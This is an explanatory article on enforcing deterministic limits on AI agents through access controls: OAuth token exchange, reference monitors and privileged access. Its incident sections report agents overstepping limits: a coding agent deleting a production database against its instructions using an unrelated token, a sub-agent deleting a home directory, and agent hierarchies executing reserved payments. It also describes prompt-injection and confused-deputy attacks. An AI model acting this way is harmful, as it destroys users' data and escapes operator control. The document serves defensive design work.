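# Deterministic limits on AI agents' actions and the access controls behind them

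## What a deterministic limit is and where it is enforced

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as issuing refunds, changing files, deploying software or paying bills, and other software carries them out. A deterministic limit is a rule on those actions that ordinary code enforces, such as a spending cap, a maximum order size or a required human signature. Given the same request and the same recorded state, the code returns the same answer, whatever the model has written. Deterministic limits work together with identity and access management (IAM), the systems that establish who or what is acting and what it may do. Without suitable access controls, an agent could bypass a spending cap in a payment program by using a password to the bank account directly.

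### The agent loop

A language model cannot pay anyone by itself. As Li, Huang and colleagues explain in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), it is a function from a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no lasting state. The software around the model, called the harness, turns it into an agent. The harness sends the model the task and a description of each available tool. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as `pay_invoice(supplier="Hale Paper", amount=430)`. Other software reads the request and makes the payment using a credential, which is a password, key or token that the payment service accepts as proof of authority. The result, such as "paid" or "unknown supplier", goes back to the model as text, and the model picks its next step. This repeats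 until the model returns a final answer instead of another tool call.

An agent's action always exists as a request before it is carried out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) centers its review of the field on this stage, and treats the model's output as an input to the permission decision, never as the decision itself. An enforcement point is the place in the software where that decision takes effect and the request goes ahead, fails or waits.

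### An agent that pays invoices

A company might have an agent that reads supplier invoices from an email inbox and pays them through a payment service. The company's policy (the written rules that the enforcement point applies) has three bands.

| Amount of the payment | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to $500 | The payment goes out automatically, as long as the day's automatic payments stay within $2,000 |
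| More than $500, up to $5,000 | The payment waits for sign-off, a person's approval of that particular payment |
| More than $5,000 | The software refuses the payment |

The company could try to impose the lowest threshold by writing "never pay more than $500" into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. That sentence is then part of the same input as the invoices, and all of that text affects the probabilities of the model's next words. The model will usually comply, but if it produces a call to pay $900, nothing blocks the payment.

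Suppose instead that the payment service compares the amount in each request with the $500 limit in the stored policy before it moves any money. Unlike the first version, this is a deterministic limit, because the comparison uses only those two numbers. A request for $900 does not go through automatically, regardless of the prompt, the invoices or the model's reasoning.

Vendors of agents make the same distinction. Anthropic tells users in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the software enforces permission rules and the model does not. Instructions in a prompt affect what the model attempts, but not what the software allows. Claude Code evaluates its three kinds of rule in a fixed order: deny, ask, then allow. The invoice policy fits that order. The software first refuses anything above $5,000, then holds anything else above $500 for a person, then allows the rest,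 subject to the daily figure.

Enforcing the daily limit requires a running total, the stored sum of what the agent has already paid automatically that day. A request for $430 passes when the total is $900 but not when it is $1,700, because the new total of $2,130 would exceed the limit. The limit is still deterministic, since the recorded total differed between the two cases. In *Intent-Driven Computing*, a paper from the company Mashin, McCann (2026) writes the condition as a function *G*(*P*, *i*, *c*) of the set of rules *P*, the proposed action *i* and the recorded context *c*. The function returns allow, deny or escalate, and must return the same decision for identical inputs. This lets the company running the agent replay last month's requests against a lower cap and count the refusals without paying anyone.

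McCann also explains why it helps to check an agent's requests instead of analysing the agent. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any general procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether a claim about its behaviour is true, such as "This agent stays within its refund limit." Checking whether a request for $430 is within the limit takes only a comparison, which McCann concedes is trivial. The hard part is building a system in which the agent can act only by submitting such a request.

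### Safeguards that depend on a model

System prompts are one kind of model-based safeguard, a restriction that depends on a model's judgement. Other kinds include training a model to refuse certain requests and having a second model review each proposed action. *Tether* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents that work through a command line, reports that many production agents use a second model in this way.

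A reviewing model has an apparent advantage over a prompt because it sits outside the agent. Li and colleagues tested the reviewers built into two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. When they simulated failures of the reviewing model, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection, the software blocked the action in all ten combinations they tried. With a working model, Codex CLI's reviewer approved 30 of 30 harmless actions and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. However, both reviewers receive the text of the action, and Codex CLI's also receives the agent's own justification, so whoever controls the agent's text controls part of the reviewer's input. Li and colleagues did not try to craft text that would get a harmful action approved, so this objection is based on the reviewers' design, not on a measured failure rate.

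Model-based safeguards are still useful. Surapani and colleagues accept that training lowers the number of bad proposals, and they treat it as a first filter before an external check that makes the final decision. A model can also notice that an invoice looks forged, which can't be detected by comparing two numbers. For anything that must not happen, though, current research mostly puts the rule in code. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents for industrial maintenance, describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant pattern of defence.

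### Why an agent proposes a bad payment

An agent can be wrong even when no attacker is involved. It may read $480.00 as $48,000, confuse two suppliers with similar names, or pay an invoice twice because the first confirmation arrived late.

The other cause is prompt injection, which is text the agent reads and the model follows as if it were an instruction. Anthropic's *How we approach security* describes it as an attacker's attempt to override or manipulate an assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text. An invoice agent is exposed to this because anyone who can email the inbox can write text that the model will read.

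A deterministic limit blocks the $48,000 payment because it exceeds $5,000, whether a misplaced decimal point or a fraudster produced the figure. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language for agents, aims to block calls that break the installed policy even when the agent proposes them deliberately. The paper also notes that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy. For example, a payment on a forged $450 invoice breaks no rule in the three bands, so it goes out automatically. The daily cap limits only how much money can leave this way.

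### The chain of parties

Several actors stand between the person who wants an invoice paid and the bank that pays it, and a limit has to work for all of them. Surapani and colleagues arrange these actors in five layers.

The user is the accounts clerk who asks the agent to pay this week's bills. The operator is the company that configures the agent, chooses its tools, sets the policy and supplies the credentials. The operator's rules may forbid something the user wants, and the operator's tools may allow actions that a particular clerk isn't entitled to take. The agent interprets the request and plans the steps. It may pass part of the work to a sub-agent, a second agent that, for example, extracts amounts from attachments. A service, here the payment service, carries out the action. Services also supply text to the agent. For example, the email system delivers the attacker's message when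 the agent queries it.

For every request that reaches the service, authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks. A valid credential is enough for authentication but often only partly settles authorization. It shows that the request came from a known program, but it doesn't show that the payment belongs to the task the clerk set.

Surapani and colleagues describe how the gap causes harm. A user allows an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment, and the agent hands the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the restriction that the task was read-only. The sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The service has authenticated its caller correctly but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment. Security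 engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program like this sub-agent, which has real authority and is led to use it on behalf of someone who lacks it. The failure occurred in delegation, the passing of limited authority from a person or agent to another agent.

Checks outside the model prevent some of this, but not all of it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested an external monitor around an agent that managed files. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and in 1,350 trials no file was deleted outside the scope of the agent's credential, meaning the actions and resources it covers. However, files inside that scope were deleted in 31 of 42 confused-deputy trials. These deletions are the file-system equivalent of the forged $450 invoice. The paper cautions that the perfect scores show that the deterministic code is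 correct and do not estimate how robust the system would be.

### The reference monitor

The standard for judging an enforcement point is more than fifty years old. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some legitimate user would write hostile programs. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

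- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a check that its subject can modify is worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs are exempt, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer of the time, whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not solve the problem, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several teams had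 already broken into it.

Li and colleagues apply the three requirements to defences for agents. A rule in a system prompt meets none of them, because the model may not follow it, injected text can override it, and nobody can inspect a neural network closely enough to verify the rule's effect. Code that intercepts tool calls can be tamper-proof and always invoked, but only for the routes it covers. The third requirement is easier to meet with simple rules. The invoice policy consists of a few comparisons and an addition, which a colleague can read in a minute, but the code that extracts the amount from the request and the code that stores the running total need the same scrutiny.

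Anderson assumed that the system had identified every user correctly and that communications were secure, so the monitor concept covers neither. For agents, IAM has to supply the identification.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, three of which recur throughout work on agents. Least privilege means giving every program and user only the authority the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident. An agent that pays invoices, for example, does not need authority to add suppliers or change its own cap. Complete mediation means that every route to a protected effect must pass through an enforcement point. Saltzer and Schroeder apply this to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well, and are skeptical of reusing an earlier approval to avoid a new check, because the authority may have changed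 since.

Their third principle, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless it meets listed conditions for permission. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If the company forgets to put a supplier on its approved list, the supplier complains about an unpaid bill and someone corrects the list. With a list of blocked suppliers instead, payments to a supplier left off by mistake go out with no sign of an error.

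Smith (2012) found in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege had become standard security practice, while two of the other principles, simplicity and complete mediation, had "failed to thrive". Those two correspond to Anderson's requirements that the enforcement mechanism be small and always invoked, so an agent's operator should not assume that existing company systems meet them.

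### Where a limit can sit, and who can change it

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a security company, defines the execution boundary as the last point at which software can still deny an action before it affects the outside world. A limit can act there or at several earlier points. The invoice agent has four main points where a limit could act.

| Place | Facts available to the check | Who could alter the limit |
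|---|---|---|
| Agent code, such as a wrapper around the payment function | The task, earlier steps and exact arguments | The agent's developers, a user who runs it on their own machine, and the agent itself if it can write to its own files |
| Tool gateway, a separate server through which tool calls pass | The arguments and the caller's credential, often without the task | The team that administers the gateway |
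| Credential, for example a key valid only for payments up to $500 | Whatever limits the issuer attached to it | Whoever issues credentials |
| Receiving service, here the payment service | The payment, the account and the credential holder | The company's account administrators and the service's provider |

Surapani and colleagues distinguish six places to put a check and find a trade-off among them. Moving a check from the model towards the resource gives it more power to enforce a limit but less context. A wrapper in the agent's code can confirm that the amount matches the invoice, but it has no effect on a payment that another program sends. The payment service can cap all payments from the account, whichever program requests them, but it may have no information about the invoice. A credential's restrictions work only if the service enforces them, and a credential cannot enforce a daily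 cap unless another component keeps the running total.

Limits are easiest to add in the agent's own code, but they are also easiest to lose there. Li and colleagues found that three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, could each write to their own settings file when running in their most permissive mode. They did not test whether the software would then adopt the change. Central administration reduces this risk. The University of Vermont, for example, tells its Claude Code users that they cannot re-allow an action that an administrator's managed rule denies.

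Surapani and colleagues recommend combining several placements. For the invoice agent, a sensible division puts the $5,000 refusal and the $2,000 daily cap in the payment service, since enforcing them requires no information about the task. The gateway can hold payments for sign-off and show the approver the invoice next to the proposed payment, while the agent's own code can check that the two amounts match. An automatic payment then has to pass the checks in all three places, and an error in one doesn't disable the others. But if a single administrator account can both raise the cap in the payment service and switch off the hold in the gateway, anyone who obtains that account's password can remove both.

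## Agent identity and delegated credentials

The $500 limit on the invoice agent works only if the payment service can tell the agent's requests from the clerk's. Suppose the clerk is allowed to pay up to $10,000 when she logs in herself. The credential the agent presents determines whether its limit is $500 or $10,000.

### Three ways to identify an agent

An agent can borrow the user's login, act under an identity of its own, or act under its own identity with the user's attached.

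| Arrangement | Largest payment the service allows | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the clerk's login | $10,000, the clerk's limit | The clerk paid $430 |
| The agent has its own identity | $500, whoever asked for the payment | The invoice agent paid $430 |
| The agent has its own identity, with the clerk's attached | $500, or less if the clerk's own limit is lower | The invoice agent paid $430 on behalf of the clerk |

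Letting an agent use a person's login takes the least work. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. The service then applies the person's limits to the agent, and the log becomes hard to interpret. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* lists three explanations for an entry under an employee's name, which looks the same in each case: the employee took the action, an agent took it for the employee, or an agent took an unexpected route through its task.

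Running an agent on an employee's own computer, under the employee's account, has the same effect. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent instead deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent running with access to the whole file system, which the user's request had not authorized.

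If the agent has its own identity, it can have a lower limit than the clerk, and the log shows that software made the payment. But the payment service has no information about who asked for the payment. A trainee who isn't allowed to make payments can ask the agent to settle a bill, and the payment goes out on the agent's authority. The risk grows if the operator gives the agent a powerful shared account. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds the assistant tried to change the permissions directly instead of filing a request, though nobody had told it to.

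Attaching the user's identity solves both problems, because the service can check the user's permissions as well as the agent's. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it.

### How the permissions combine

When an agent acts for someone, its effective authority should be the intersection of what the user may do, what the agent may do and what the task calls for:

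*A*(effective) = *A*(user) ∩ *A*(agent) ∩ *A*(task)

An action is in the intersection only if all three allow it. When they limit an amount, the smallest limit applies. The clerk may pay $10,000, the agent's grant is $500, and her instruction to pay this week's bills sets no limit, so the agent may pay up to $500. A request for $900 fails, even though the clerk could make that payment herself. If a colleague with a $200 limit gives the agent the same instruction, the agent may pay only up to $200, so nobody gains authority by going through the agent. The task can reduce the limit further. Once the agent is handling a particular invoice from Hale Paper, the task covers only one payment of $430 to that supplier.

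The same reasoning applies when the agent passes work to a sub-agent. Xu and colleagues state the principle that delegation may copy or narrow authority the user has already granted, but may not create it, widen it, or activate it early. If *A*ₖ is the authority after *k* handoffs, then *A*ₖ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ₖ. A sub-agent with a $2,000 grant for its other work still can't pay more than $500 when working for the invoice agent.

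Narrowing limits each request but not the total across requests. Surapani and colleagues note that one agent can delegate work to several others. If the invoice agent gives two sub-agents authority for $500 each, neither has more than its parent had, yet together they can pay out $1,000. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such combined effects among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. To stay within the parent's limit, the two sub-agents would need to share a running total.

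### One delegated payment, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is a standard for giving a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. An authorization server establishes who is asking and issues an access token, which the program attaches to its requests. The token is often a small signed record with named fields. Many agents already use OAuth. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the primary method of authorizing access in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools.

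Suppose the agent has reached the $430 invoice from Hale Paper. Its software holds one token for the logged-in clerk and another for the agent. It sends both to the authorization server and asks for a new one, using the procedure in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues). The new token names the clerk in its `sub` (subject) field and the agent in its `act` (actor) field, so the payment service can log both.

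The agent's software has to send both the user's token and the agent's. Descope, a vendor of login software, explains that a request with only the user's token produces impersonation, because the server has no agent identity to include in the new token. The user's token can also carry a `may_act` field naming the parties that may exchange it, which the server can check before approving the exchange.

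The exchange is a natural point to compute the intersection, but the standard leaves that to the authorization server's own rules. A server that copies all of the clerk's permissions into the new token will record both identities correctly and still let the agent pay $10,000. If a sub-agent takes over, a further exchange can nest the invoice agent's name inside the `act` field. Under the specification, services should base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, so the nested names can help an investigator afterwards but don't limit what the sub-agent can do.

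The token also has to express what the agent may do. An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as `payments.write`, with no agreed place for an amount. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an extension of OAuth, allow a structured description instead. The agent's software can send one along with the exchange request:

```json
{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["pay"],
  "supplier": "Hale Paper",
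  "invoice": "HP-1187",
  "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "430.00" }
}
```

The authorization server compares this description with the clerk's permissions and the agent's grant. If both allow the payment, the server puts the description in the token. The payment service compares the payment request with the token, so it accepts $430 to Hale Paper and rejects $480. The company and the payment service must agree beforehand on what a `supplier_payment` contains, and the service must check every field. If it ignores the amount, the description gives no more protection than the label did.

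A token for one payment should also work only once. Biometric Update proposes this rule for access requests. The agent's authority expires if unused, and the receiving system accepts it only once. If the reply is lost and the agent resends the identical request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The same rule would stop an agent from paying an invoice twice if the first confirmation is late.

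Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), another extension, ties a token to a private key that stays with the agent's software. The software creates a key pair, and the authorization server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the software signs a short proof that contains the type of request, the service's address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The payment service checks the signature against the key identified in the token. Someone who finds the token in a log file cannot produce the proof without the private key.

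DPoP's signature does not cover the request body, which normally contains the amount, so the service must still compare the request with the RAR description. DPoP also does not help when the agent has followed a malicious instruction, because the agent's software signs that request like any other.

The last step takes place inside the payment service, which may consist of several programs: one receives the request, another updates the ledger and a third instructs the bank. If each program receives only the identity of the program that called it, the information about the clerk, the agent and the $430 is lost after the first step. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) defines a token that carries the user's identity, the calling software's identity and the authorization details along the whole chain, so the program that instructs the bank can check the amount again.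 The design covers programs within one trusted domain, such as a single company's systems. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension for agents. The draft's April version adds one field for the acting agent and another for the person or system that set it to work.

### Identities for software, and the state of the standards

All of this assumes that the agent's software can prove which program it is. A password in a configuration file is weak proof, because anyone who copies the file can pose as the agent. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) instead gives running programs cryptographic identities. SPIRE, an implementation of SPIFFE, checks facts about a program, such as the machine and container it runs in, against a list the operator has registered. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived identity and renews it automatically.

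Booth and colleagues present SPIFFE as one way to identify and authenticate agents. But a SPIFFE identity describes only the software, not the clerk or the $500 grant, so the company still needs token exchange. Two runs of the invoice agent will also normally have the same identity, even if one of them has just read a malicious email.

Most of these specifications come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. They are at different stages in late 2026.

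| Specification | What it contributes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Both identities in one token | Published as a Proposed Standard |
| Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) | One action on one resource, with an amount | Published as a Proposed Standard |
| DPoP (RFC 9449) | A token that a thief cannot use without the key | Published as a Proposed Standard |
| SPIFFE | An identity for a running program | Published outside the IETF, with working software |
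| Tulshibagwale and colleagues' transaction tokens | Context that survives a chain of services | Draft; the working group plans to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026 |
| Raut's extension for agents | Fields for the agent and for whoever started it | One person's draft, which no working group has adopted |

Proposed Standard is the first level of the IETF's standards track, and many specifications in everyday use never moved past it. So a company can use published standards for every step until a request reaches the payment service, provided its authorization server and payment provider support them. For requests that cross between organizations, the IETF has a separate specification, OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains. According to *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), a report by one implementer, the steering group had approved it by June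 2026 and it was waiting for publication.

Products that support the published standards may still not work together. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, another draft by an individual, says that systems represent the actor inconsistently and that companies use proprietary conventions instead. It proposes fixed meanings for three fields, which identify the registered application, the person who authorized the action and the agent that carries it out. A payment service that confuses the application with the agent may log the chat application's name instead of the agent's.

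### Static keys and coarse scopes

Many agents use none of these mechanisms. The fastest way to connect an agent to a service is to give the agent an API key, a long string that the service accepts from any caller. NIST's August post points out that such a key does not prove identity and usually gives access to everything the service's interface offers. People also leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. A key may work for years, even if the agent it was issued to exists for only ten minutes. The later section on privileged accounts describes vaults and proxies, which can keep a key out of the agent's reach.

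Replacing the key with an OAuth token does not by itself narrow the agent's authority. NIST warns that broad roles and accumulated permissions survive the move to modern protocols. If a payment provider offers only the scope `payments.write`, the company cannot put its $500 limit in the token, however well its own authorization server works. The company then has to enforce the limit in a gateway or in the account's settings, and prevent the agent from using the token to call the provider directly.

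In August 2025, attackers exploited tokens of this kind belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams made by Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, recounts that the attackers stole Drift's OAuth tokens, used them to copy data from more than 700 organizations, and then searched that data for further credentials. Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, blames the breadth of the tokens, which gave the attackers the same rarely reviewed access that Drift had for all its work.

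Narrower scopes would have reduced what each token exposed, but a thief could still have used the token. Okta, which sells identity software, said that a restriction on where its token could be used had protected the company. A service can impose such a restriction by accepting a token only from listed network addresses. This check is deterministic and doesn't require the service to recognise an attack. DPoP offers similar protection without tying the agent to particular addresses, unless the thieves take the private key along with the token.

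Kovalsky also describes how an agent's access grows after approval. An agent picks up the permissions of each system it joins, developers connect it to new tools to solve immediate problems, and nobody removes broad permissions once the agent is working. In May 2026 the US agencies CISA and NSA, with partners in four other countries, told organizations to determine exactly what an agent can reach before giving it access, and to review this as it changes.

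### A valid token with a wrong request

Norm Hardy named the confused deputy in a 1988 paper of that title. His example was a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the computer's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

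In Hardy's case, the compiler got its authority from the operator and the file name from the user. No check failed, but the system did not check whether that user was allowed to write to the file. Attaching the user's identity to each request corrects this. When the trainee asks the invoice agent to pay a bill, the system now refuses because she and the agent have no permissions in common.

The forged $450 invoice from the previous section is a harder case. The forger has no account with the company and does not appear in the token. The token names the clerk and the agent, each of which may pay $450, and the clerk did ask the agent to pay this week's bills. The token is genuine, the proof of possession is correct, and the log will show that the agent paid on the clerk's behalf. Surapani and colleagues argue that the authorization decision has to consider both what authority the agent has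 received and whether the content that prompted the action may invoke that authority. OAuth addresses only the authority the agent has received.

A narrow definition of the task can close much of the gap, but it depends on who writes the RAR description. If the agent fills in the supplier and the amount from the forged email, the authorization server will issue a token for the fraudulent payment. If ordinary code takes them from the company's approved purchase orders, the forged invoice matches no order and the agent gets no token. Biometric Update's design for access requests follows this principle. The user's identity comes from her login session, the dashboard comes from a catalogue of items she may see, and the agent shows her what it will submit before she confirms. The company must also protect its purchase orders, because an agent that can create one can authorize its own payment.

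### Agents that delegate to other agents

Agents can also exceed their authority when nobody attacks the system. Xu and colleagues tested this with 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. In each task, the agent does some preparatory work but must leave other actions for the user to approve. In one, the agent checks pending vendor payments and prepares a batch, and the user says that nothing may go out before she approves it, but the agent has a working tool for issuing payments. An average of about three actions per task require approval, and 99% of those actions are irreversible. None of the material contains a malicious instruction, so the only pressure on the agents is the ordinary tendency to finish the job.

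The researchers gave the tasks to single agents, to networks of equal agents and to hierarchies in which supervisors divided the work among subordinates. Averaged over five models, single agents carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, networks of equals in 0.7% and hierarchies in 11.7%. Hierarchies also completed more of the work, 97.1% of tasks against about 86%, so a company might choose one. The rate of unauthorized actions rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. A network of eight equals had as many agents carrying out tasks as the deepest hierarchy but stayed below 1%, so the number of agents does not explain the rise. However, deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and more exposure to tool calls, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of depth.

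More than 70% of the lost restrictions were dropped at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task for the other agents. Some models rarely take reserved actions even when the restriction has been lost. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol weakened or dropped the user's restriction in 44.7% of runs, but hierarchies made up entirely of Sol agents carried out reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. That rose to 24.9% when Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work. A company that tested only Sol before deploying the mixed team would have missed the increase. The counts of reserved actions come from fixed rules, so they are more reliable than the figures for lost restrictions, which were judged by a language model.

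Xu and colleagues then added two defences, Source and Chain. Both turn the user's request into a policy with one rule for each tool and check every call against that policy. Source keeps the policy outside the group of agents and always uses the original version. Chain passes the policy from agent to agent, and each agent may narrow it but never widen it.

| | Source | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved actions carried out | Fewer with every model, but not zero | None |
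| Necessary calls blocked | At most 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
| Effect on completed tasks | At most 4.5 percentage points | A loss of up to 36.3 percentage points |

The narrowing rule therefore worked, since no agent exceeded the user's authority. But the agents that delegated work could not predict what later steps would need, so they passed on too few permissions. For example, an invoice agent might give a sub-agent permission to read invoices but not purchase orders, which would leave the sub-agent unable to check any of the invoices. This is a reason to keep the original grant where the payment service can consult it, and to have ordinary code write any narrower version.

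The experiment did not use OAuth tokens. In both defences, a model wrote the first policy from the user's request, so neither defence is deterministic end to end. In the main runs, the software automatically approved every confirmation request. A person might have refused some of the reserved actions that Source let through.

### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems with commercial products, is working out how to apply existing identity standards to agents. Booth and colleagues opened the project with a concept paper in February 2026. They asked, among other things, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. The first phase covers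 agents inside organizations and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources.

The paper drew more than 600 responses, which informed the August post on shared credentials, static keys and broad scopes. That post also warns against substituting constant approval requests for proper permissions. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The same month, according to FedScoop, the NCCoE outlined a demonstration in which agents will identify themselves and obtain authorization in a software development environment.

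On October 27 NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, under these principles, every agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter. To prevent confused deputy problems, NIST calls for combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions.

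These principles are guidance, and NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them. The NCCoE is still soliciting comments on the project, with no fixed deadline, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the government's new term for AI). It plans to produce a practice guide with example systems and build details from its laboratories.

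## Privileged accounts, temporary access and credential proxies

The invoice agent's $2,000 daily cap protects the company only if nobody misuses the administrator account that can raise it. An action is privileged if it can cause serious damage directly or can remove the limits on other actions. Examples include changing permissions, deleting production data (the live data a business runs on), deploying code and moving large sums of money. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) also recommends requiring approval for publishing material outside the company, exporting data in bulk and making expensive calls.

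The worst case therefore depends on what a few accounts can do. An account that can change permissions can grant itself any other permission, and one that can deploy code can install a version of the payment service without the $500 check. Privileged access management (PAM) is the part of IAM that protects these accounts by storing their credentials, granting access for short periods and recording how that access is used.

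### A production database deleted in nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. The company's founder wrote a public account while the data still seemed lost (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Railway, the hosting company, published a response by one of its staff (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

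The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for an API token, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. With a single request to Railway, it deleted the volume that held the live database. Its standing instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

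Crane had created the token to add and remove domain names, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. It was long-lived and gave access to everything in the account, the broadest kind of token Railway issues. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower one was available. Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and says that a project token can be limited further to one environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have kept the agent out of the live database. But none of the three kinds of token Abdelwahab lists is limited to managing domains, so even a careful customer would have had to store a token with more access than the job needed.

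Railway's safeguards also had a gap. When a customer deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could undo the deletion. The same deletion through the API took effect immediately. The delay therefore did not cover deletions by programs, which is a failure of complete mediation.

Railway recovered the data, but by then Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and calendars. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives this incident as the reason. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups, which had appeared lost after the agent's request. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway also planned to reassess its token permissions.

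The delay is a deterministic limit that applies whichever token comes with the request. It helps only if someone notices the deletion within two days, and it doesn't protect against an agent that copies data. PAM acts earlier by controlling whether an agent can get a powerful credential and how long that credential works.

### Vaults

A vault is a server that stores encrypted secrets and releases one only to a caller it has authenticated and its rules allow. Programs fetch a secret when they need it, so nobody has to leave a copy in a file. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a set of agents in healthcare, reports that an audit found credentials in shell start-up files, in project settings and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read. Crane's token was also in a file. With a vault, a company can replace a key in one place and has a record of which program fetched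 it.

The vault stops protecting a secret once it hands it over. Kenney and colleagues point out that if the agent receives the secret as text, usable copies can end up in the conversation history, logs, error messages, the agent's long-term memory and code it writes. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that agent software still handles secrets without standard practices.

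The vault's location also matters. In an interview with Help Net Security, *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax says that putting a vault on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret. A vault also collects many secrets in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite the case of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In 2024, it detected unauthorized access to one of its stores of secrets and advised affected users to replace their credentials.

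### Just-in-time elevation

Many privileged roles sit unused most of the time. A maintenance agent, for example, might need to be a database administrator for only one hour a week. If it holds the role permanently, anyone who steals its credentials can use the role during the other 167 hours. Just-in-time elevation gives the agent the role only when it requests it and removes it afterwards.

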